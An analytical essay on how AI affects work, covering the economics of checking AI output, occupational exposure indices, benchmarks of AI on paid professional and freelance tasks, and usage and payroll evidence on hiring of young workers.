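In one of Lijo's examples, where a missed error wastes ten hours, checking an AI's drafts is worthwhile until fewer than 0.85% of them are wrong. A firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI had reached that level. Until then, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, because a sensible worker checks its drafts less.

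Workers who trust the AI too much look even more productive. In the same example, someone who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the net loss is about 34 minutes once the extra errors are counted. This applies if the AI's true error rate is above about 8.5%. Delegation can therefore benefit a worker while harming the employer, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows with a more general model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which puts pressure on firms to use unchecked output.

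Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If an AI takes ten steps without a check and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it succeeds at all ten only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. To succeed at all ten 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Checking only at the end can still be the fastest option. Suppose each of the ten steps takes 60 minutes by hand and a check takes 12. Checking every step and redoing the failures takes 150 minutes, compared with 600 for doing everything by hand. Checking only at the end takes 20 minutes if the worker can rerun the AI after a failure, but about 253 if the worker must then redo everything by hand.

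Demirer and colleagues show that it can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better. In their example, AI is unreliable at the middle step of three, which a person could do in six minutes. Giving AI all three steps takes about 16 minutes of human time, while assigning each step separately to whichever of the two requires less human time takes 35 minutes. The order of the steps also matters. In a four-step example, a firm gives AI the two steps that are easier for it if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if they are apart. Two jobs with the same exposure score could therefore change by different amounts.

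The model assumes that the last check catches every failure and that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its final step. That seems optimistic, since a wrong figure from the second step can look plausible in the finished report. Longer checks would make long chains less attractive.

### What puts an occupation early

If these arguments are right, unreliable AI will affect an occupation early if its work is digital, its tasks are short, its output is easy to check, errors do little harm, and the law doesn't require a qualified person to do the work. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of work. Its entries are judgements based on the theory, not measurements.

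| Work | Reasons to expect early effects | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Short digital conversations, many with standard answers | Customers may believe a confident wrong answer |
| Translation | Digital text that divides into short passages | Checking needs someone who knows both languages |
| Routine writing | Reading a draft is faster than writing one | Facts take longer to check than style |
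| Data entry | Short, repetitive digital tasks | Checking by eye can take almost as long as typing |
| Junior programming | Automated tests catch many errors | Tests can miss security flaws and poor design |
| Nursing | AI can help with notes and schedules | Physical care, dangerous errors, licensing |
| Building trades | AI can help with quotes and invoices | Most of the work is physical, and every site differs |
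| Licensed judgement, such as a judge's ruling | AI can help with research and drafting | A qualified person must take responsibility |

Data entry is easy, but delegating it to an unreliable AI may not save time, because checking a record can take almost as long as typing it. If typing takes 60 seconds, checking takes 50, and a person retypes every record the AI gets wrong, the AI must succeed more than five times out of six to save any time. Software that compares records automatically can remove the need for manual checking, so data entry should change earliest where such software exists.

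The model helps explain why AI might affect junior programmers before senior ones. A junior programmer often writes a first version that a senior colleague reviews. AI competes directly with juniors at writing the first version, while reviewing it takes experience that juniors have not yet acquired. More code to review could even make senior programmers more valuable, at least until AI can review code reliably.

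Many nurses, builders and judges could still use AI every day. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) describes a plumber called out to a burst pipe. A language model can draft the scheduling message and issue the invoice, but no deployed system can crawl under the sink. Automating the paperwork might save the plumber an hour a day without reducing the number of plumbers needed.

Occupations whose tasks are affected early won't necessarily lose jobs early. Customer support seems particularly vulnerable to both, since customers won't have many more problems just because solving them gets cheaper. Cheaper programming, however, could create a lot of new demand for software. Cheaper translation could do the same for translated text, though human translators would benefit only if the extra text still needed their attention.

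### How the rankings were built

Researchers have been ranking occupations by their estimated exposure to automation for more than a decade. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study, *The Future of Employment*, covered 702 US occupations. They labelled 70 by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier to extend the labels to the rest. The classifier used nine features that make work hard to automate, such as dexterity and social skills, from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Telemarketers and data entry keyers were among the occupations most at risk, and the study put 47% of US employment at high risk. Critics replied that occupations mix tasks that are easy to automate with tasks that are hard to automate. According to Gupta and Kumar, later estimates that accounted for this put only 9–14% of jobs in OECD countries at high risk.

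In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate individual tasks for exposure to language models. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without reducing quality. In the 60-minute delegation example, halving the time would require a success rate of 70%. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and roughly 19% had at least half. Writers, survey researchers and translators ranked high in exposure.

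The International Labour Organization's 2025 index of occupational exposure to AI combined ratings from workers in Poland with expert judgement and AI predictions. Clerical jobs such as data entry and typing scored highest. About a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure, but only about 3% were in the most exposed group.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, also account for the consequences of errors. They had four language models rate 2,087 work activities on how well AI could do them alone and how bad a failure would be. An activity that AI can do without other tools scores 1 if failure would be a minor problem, 0.7 if it might lose a client, at most 0.3 if it might lead to a lawsuit, and 0 if it might kill someone. Each task takes the score of its lowest-scoring activity, and an occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted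 by importance.

Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, followed by editors, mathematicians, typists and technical writers. Data entry keyers and receptionists are also in the top 15, but translators and programmers are not. Only 4.4% of the 923 occupations score 0.6 or more. Dishwashers, cement masons and oral surgeons score zero.

The surgeons' score of zero is an assumption built into the formula, which gives zero to any potentially fatal activity. Gao and Huang changed the penalties for risk and got nearly the same ranking, but this doesn't test the ratings themselves. Ratings from a panel of 31 experts correlated closely with the models' on what AI could do (0.88), but less closely on risk (0.53 and 0.57 for the panel's two groups). The models' ratings are therefore weakest on risk, the factor that the index adds. The four models were also fairly small and dated from 2024, so their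 ratings are a questionable guide to what AI can do in 2026.

### Where the rankings disagree

Exposure estimates have changed most for physical work since 2013. Gao and Huang's other paper, *The atomic structure of work*, finds that hands-on work with tools was among the most exposed under Frey and Osborne's scores and is now the least exposed, while planning and design has become more exposed. Data entry has stayed near the top of the ranking. An exposure index therefore partly reflects the technology of its time, and better robots could change the order again. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that exposure to robots is negatively correlated with exposure to language models.

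Recent indices of exposure to AI agree fairly well overall. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between two common ones. Many of the indices rely on the same O\*NET descriptions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The papers disagree more about licensed judgement. Gupta and Kumar rate 236 occupations in finance, law, healthcare, sales and administration by how much of a whole workflow an AI agent could complete. Judges and credit analysts rank near the top. Their formula reduces a task's score by 30% if the task involves legal accountability, but it detects this mainly from keywords in the task description. In Gao and Huang's index, a risk of legal action caps an activity's score at 0.3. They disagree largely about whether legal responsibility slows AI down a little or almost stops it, and neither paper measures that.

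Studies also disagree about how to count tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software that doesn't exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) gave these tasks half credit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using an updated version of the same scale. Their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study if such tasks get half credit, but more if they get none. Data can't settle how much credit is right, because that depends on whether "exposed" means exposed now or after companies have built the software.

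None of these indices separately measures how long it takes to check the AI's work. Gao and Huang's top three occupations include mathematicians, whose proofs can take other experts weeks to verify. Receptionists score slightly lower, although anyone can see at a glance whether an appointment is in the right slot.

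## Tests of AI systems on paid work

Exposure rankings depend on judgements about what AI could do. A more direct approach is to give AI systems tasks that people do for pay and grade the results. OpenAI did this in September 2025 and found that the best model matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of the tasks. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test in which the best system completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Both tests included GPT-5, so differences in the models tested don't fully explain the gap.

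### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, about 30 per occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a government service representative answers an inquiry about a retirement savings plan. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

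The headline scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the professional and the model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work was the model's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a fair amount of each score probably reflects taste.

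Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 scored 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Claude was strongest on the appearance of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

OpenAI published its results by occupation in a chart without exact figures. In some occupations every model did poorly, and in others several models came close to the professionals. By sector, the best models came close in government, retail and wholesale trade. Each occupation's score depends on only five tasks, so even exact figures would be weak evidence about a particular job. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

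OpenAI also asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by these ratings no more than about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and no more than about 2% was dangerous.

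Trying a model first saves time only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. This is the break-even rate because reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average and doing the task by hand took 404. OpenAI calculates that a professional who tried GPT-4o once and redid the failures by hand would be slower than one working alone, while one who used GPT-5 the same way would be about 12% faster.

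Scores have risen a lot since then. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare several of these tests for the research group Epoch AI. They report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score in February 2026, at 74%. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in 14%. Much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since. But some of the tasks have become easier with age. About 5% assume a date that has now passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now write in hindsight.

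### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole projects. They bought samples of past work, along with the briefs and input files, from experienced freelancers hired mostly through Upwork. The 240 projects in the final set represent more than 6,000 hours of work and about $144,000 in fees. The average project took 29 hours, and the median was 11.5. The projects include making a 3D model and five product animations of a set of earbuds from photographs, and arranging *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments.

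Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if most of them think the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach, because almost all the AI work failed and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

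The best system at launch was Manus, a commercial AI agent that successfully completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average fee. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables were far too short, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, data collection from the web, and interactive charts.

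By mid-2026 the top score was six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 projects, and it could vary from roughly 11% to 21% just by chance in which projects were chosen. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists no newer model, so the effect of Astra and its competitors is unknown.

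Some of the improvement came from giving the systems more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Better models must still account for much of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had extended the time limit and added software. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's fee of $200.

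The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on earlier models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while the human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws. Checking such work properly means opening the project in design software, which takes time and skill.

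### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests shorter office tasks in a more realistic setting. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, which take an expert about two hours on average. The tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces, each with applications and many files, including some about unrelated clients. In a legal task, the AI might have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains material on another client and on privacy laws from other jurisdictions.

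About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, which an AI model grades against a list of criteria. An answer must meet every criterion to pass, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study that reuses the test. When the test launched in January 2026, the best scores were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% overall in February. These scores don't show how the models compare with people, because experts completed only a sample of the tasks. The task writers used AI to make some tasks harder, so the test may be harder than typical work in these professions.

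A newer test with longer professional tasks suggests that models have improved since then, although its scores aren't directly comparable. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, with verifiable outcomes. On its autumn 2026 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Gemini passed only four more tasks than Astra, so the ranking means little. Gemini's average score was 77.4%, much higher than its pass rate, which suggests that many of its failed attempts were mostly right.

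| Test | Average human time | Comparison | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | A professional's work, judged by experts | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A freelancer's work, judged as a client would | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A list of criteria, checked by AI | 22.7–27.3%, by profession (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

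### Why the first two tests disagreed

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, attributes the gap to the content and context of the tests' tasks. Context probably explains less of the gap than content does. GDPval's requests are easier than most office work because they contain everything the model needs, but Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs also contain everything needed.

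The requirement that a client would accept the work does not explain much of the gap between the tests either. Experts' ratings suggest that at least 80% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was usable, even though it won or tied a far smaller share of comparisons. If GDPval had counted all usable work as a success, the gap would have been even larger.

The main difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the kind of work. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, and the results are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, audio and 3D modelling, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. That requirement excluded back-end programming, which is one of AI's strengths. A freelance project also has an O-ring problem of its own, because its many parts must fit together. If a house looks different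 in each view, the client will reject the whole job, even if every picture is good on its own.

This kind of work is also harder for models to check. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not check and correct their own results, especially in architecture, games and web development. To find a fault in a 3D model, an agent has to operate design software and interpret what it sees, which is harder than rereading a report.

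Models' success seems to depend less on a project's length than on the kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rates do not fall on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from it. Models can also complete some very long programming tasks. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a test in which models recreate a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251, while the test's developers estimate that a person would need two to 17 weeks. The model could run the original program and compare results as it worked, whereas a freelance designer has no such way to check a design against a client's taste.

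The gap between the best scores on the two tests grew from 45 percentage points at launch to about 70 in February 2026. The best Remote Labor Index score has since risen by another 12 points, but the gap would still be 58 points even if the best GDPval score had stayed at 74%. AI is improving quickly on both kinds of work, but it still fails about five out of six freelance projects.

### A test with a robot

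None of these tests includes physical work. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts formed two random teams and tried to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a repeat, which Clark dates to May 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks without human help in 9 minutes 35 seconds. It still could not make the robot bring the ball back, although people could do so with a handheld controller. The human times come from only two small teams on one day, and a researcher still had to plug in the laptop and approve commands during the repeat. The four tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the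 robot's camera and writing software to detect the ball, so the experiment is better evidence about robot programmers than about plumbers or nurses.

### Occupations within reach

The tests suggest that a system below expert level can already do much of the written, self-contained work in many office jobs. This includes preparing quotes, answering routine inquiries in writing, compiling reports from supplied material, collecting data and writing software to a clear specification. Sales support staff, government service representatives, writers of routine reports and junior programmers do a lot of this work. The picture is less clear for junior bankers, consultants and lawyers. Models fail too many of these workers' tasks to work unchecked, but models that succeed on 30–45% of them could still save time where checking is quick. Architects, product designers and video producers look safer for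 now, at least when a client wants a complete project.

These judgements are about tasks, and the tests leave out much of what makes up an occupation. GDPval excludes work that requires communication with other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves talking to a client or working in a team. The tests therefore provide little evidence about live customer support, which in theory should be among the first jobs affected.

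Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores would change how people do these jobs rather than replace them, with workers spending more time delegating to AI and checking its output. The tests may understate this effect. A floor plan that an architect could correct in an hour earns no credit on the Remote Labor Index, though it might save days of work. The AI also gets only one attempt at the brief, without any questions or feedback, whereas freelancers can show a client a draft and revise it.

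GDPval also leaves out liability. A report with a slightly dull layout and a report that recommends fraud each count as one loss. An employer would care far more about the second, and in a licensed profession someone would be accountable for it.

The context a worker builds up over months is the hardest thing to test. OpenAI ran a small test of missing context by cutting its GDPval requests to 42% of their usual length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. An experienced employee would often know those details from earlier projects or could ask a colleague.

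## Usage, adoption and employment data

Tests measure how well AI does tasks that researchers choose, while usage records show which tasks people actually give it and payroll data show how employers respond. By mid-2026, US payrolls showed no sign of job losses across the economy. However, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22–25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in other jobs. Researchers still disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

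### What people use AI for

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to items from O\*NET's list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the AI did. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's goal is to repair equipment but the AI's action is to explain something. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40% of conversations. People mostly wanted to learn, communicate or write, and the AI mostly provided and explained information.

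The researchers, who all worked for Microsoft, then gave each occupation i a score:

aᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ

The sum covers the occupation's activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. For each activity j, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance to the occupation. An activity with a tenth of the total weight, c = 0.8 and s = 0.5 would add 0.04. The final score averages the results for user goals and AI actions.

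Media and communication workers score highest of the occupational groups (0.38), followed by sales representatives for services (0.35) and information clerks (0.33). Home health aides and nursing assistants score 0.04. Porters and bellhops score 0.30, slightly more than computer occupations, presumably because answering guests' questions counts as information work. This is a reason not to read the scores as a list of jobs at risk. Tomlinson and colleagues make a similar point using the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

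The scores correlate fairly well with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (0.73) but hardly at all with wages (0.13). They also describe a 2024 chatbot, from before most people had access to agents that could work alone for hours.

The more recent Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. In the June 2026 edition, the latest as of mid-November, Anthropic (2026) reports that 20% of work conversations produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% an email. About 35% of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend conversations were personal.

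How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the task. In Claude's chat and office products, a typical conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers, a typical session that produces one has a single human prompt. Writing the same piece can therefore look like collaboration or automation, depending on the product.

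The roughly 9,700 users Anthropic also surveyed thought AI could do more of their work than usage records suggest, but less than ratings of its theoretical capability suggest. Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The sample is far from typical, since 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

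### Agents that people have set up

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI*, studied "skill files", which tell an agent how to carry out a particular task. Someone who writes one probably means to use the agent repeatedly, whereas a conversation may be a casual experiment. They started with 3.8 million files from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept about 888,000 that had distinct, work-related descriptions in English.

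The method compares these descriptions with 17,951 task statements in O\*NET. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skill files, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Computer programmers score highest at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts, and oral surgeons score lowest at 0.041.

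Averaging over every file is questionable because a task that vaguely resembles thousands of files can outrank one for which somebody has built an excellent tool. The method also doesn't identify who wrote each file, so the seventh-place ranking of industrial production managers doesn't show that any of them have set up an agent. The people who share files on GitHub are mostly technically skilled early adopters.

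Lee and colleagues compare the occupations in the top half of their index with those that Frey and Osborne considered high-risk in 2013. The number of occupations in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, is 0.33, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the groups are mostly distinct. Two unrelated groups that each contained half of all occupations would also be expected to produce 0.33, because a quarter of occupations would be in both and three quarters in at least one. Half of each group would then also be in the other. The 2013 ranking therefore seems to be unrelated, rather than inversely related, to where people build agents.

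The new index correlates more strongly with recent measures. Its rank correlation is 0.56 with a rating of how well reinforcement learning could automate each occupation's tasks, 0.47 with a version of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings, and 0.26 with Claude usage. The low correlation with Claude usage is a little odd, since the index also measures actual use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people build agents only where AI can do the work reliably, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost no effort.

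### How much more work gets done

Programmers' use of AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests, proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline, but this count does not show how many of the changes were useful.

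Anthropic has published figures for its own staff, who have unusually good access to AI. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, code changes per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, and invoices processed per employee in accounts payable rose 1.4-fold. Deals may have risen less than code changes because they also depend on customers' decisions. Anthropic was also growing quickly, so some of the rise in deals probably reflects greater demand for its products.

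Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, a large-scale case of the checking problem from economic theory. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading all their output.

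For *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They found that the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise roles around AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* adds that faster programming helped less when code review, sales and management decisions could not keep up. One company tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, but the reviewers resisted, and its leaders considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.

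### The payroll study

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses firms that were in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and follows employment by age.

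Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. For example, a graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer still has a job, but widens the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the comparison group.

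Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Richardson, writing for ADP Research, reports that in the year to June 2026, employment fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and grew by 0.6% in the least exposed ones.

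The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Dismissals did not increase. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay did not adjust in a similar way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. The decline is concentrated in the first group. Among workers aged 22–25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower where automated use was one standard deviation higher. This association weakens with age, and among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where AI was used more as a helper. The pattern is what one would expect if AI replaces beginners' tasks and makes experience more valuable,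 but the evidence relies on one AI company's usage data and on Claude's own labelling of those conversations.

### Other explanations for the gap

Occupations exposed to AI tend to need more education and can more often be done from home, among other differences. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the first version of the payroll result to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22–25. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

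| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference. Using a measure of remote work by Lambert and Schindler (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explains a small part of it. Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation because employers may find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. The difference also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

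Education is a much better rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. This may mean that demand for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, and a general fall in demand for graduates is hard to square with that.

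Timing is also a problem. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That is suspiciously early, since ChatGPT came out on November 30 and few employers could have changed their hiring in response that year.

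In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. Earlier versions of the study used such estimates for their headline results, which were 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. Those results are not directly comparable with the 19% figure, which comes from a simpler measure. On that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points since then. The researchers present the results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

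### What other designs can rule out

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

This result is better evidence about cause and effect than the payroll study's, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used chatbots and could compare them with similar workers. It makes a large early effect on the pay or hours of existing workers very unlikely, at least in Denmark. But they surveyed workers in 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were common, and comparing employed people provides little evidence about applicants who never got a job. The Danish result is therefore compatible with the payroll gap.

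Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so an occupation's unemployment rate can stay the same when hiring falls. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared occupations by observed exposure to AI. TechInformed reports that they found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22–25.

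The payroll data are better at detecting missing hires, and they rule out mass job losses at the firms in the sample up to June 2026. They cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects educated young workers. A better test would compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't, although early adopters probably differ in other ways, such as how fast they are growing.

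The payroll study also counts only full-time employees, so it would miss a translator who loses freelance clients or an overseas call centre that loses a contract. These may be some of the easiest cuts to make, since a company can stop ordering the work.

### Evidence from autumn 2026

Anthropic's interviews, published on 23 November, fit the payroll pattern well. According to Under30CEO, only two of the 58 companies said that AI had completely eliminated a role and that someone had lost their job as a result. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while ten had hired more because of it, mostly for IT support and to set up AI systems. Nine had cut contracted work, including outsourced programming and customer support. Five had pushed out staff who refused to use AI.

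The companies were all Claude customers, and Anthropic chose them for variety, so the proportions don't apply to US businesses in general. Executives may also prefer to blame slow hiring on AI rather than on weak sales. But companies have little reason to volunteer that they dismissed people, so the low number of reported layoffs may be too low.

Financial Express reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. These shares don't show whether Anthropic hired fewer juniors, because it would have hired as many as before if its total technical hiring had tripled. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It might be one for software firms, but few employers have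 their own frontier model or are growing as fast.

### How large the effects are

If AI is a main cause of the gap, its effects on labour have appeared first among people trying to start careers in exposed occupations. This partly supports the claim that people will first notice weak AGI as a shock to certain jobs. The effects are concentrated, but "shock" is a strong word for them. The gap has opened over more than three years, mostly without dismissals, and young applicants may notice it long before experienced workers do.

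The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and their employment fell by about 2% while the whole sample grew by 6%. If their employment had also grown by 6%, these firms would employ about 8% more of them. That shortfall is large for the age group, but even if AI caused all of it, the effect is less than 0.8% of the sample's workforce.

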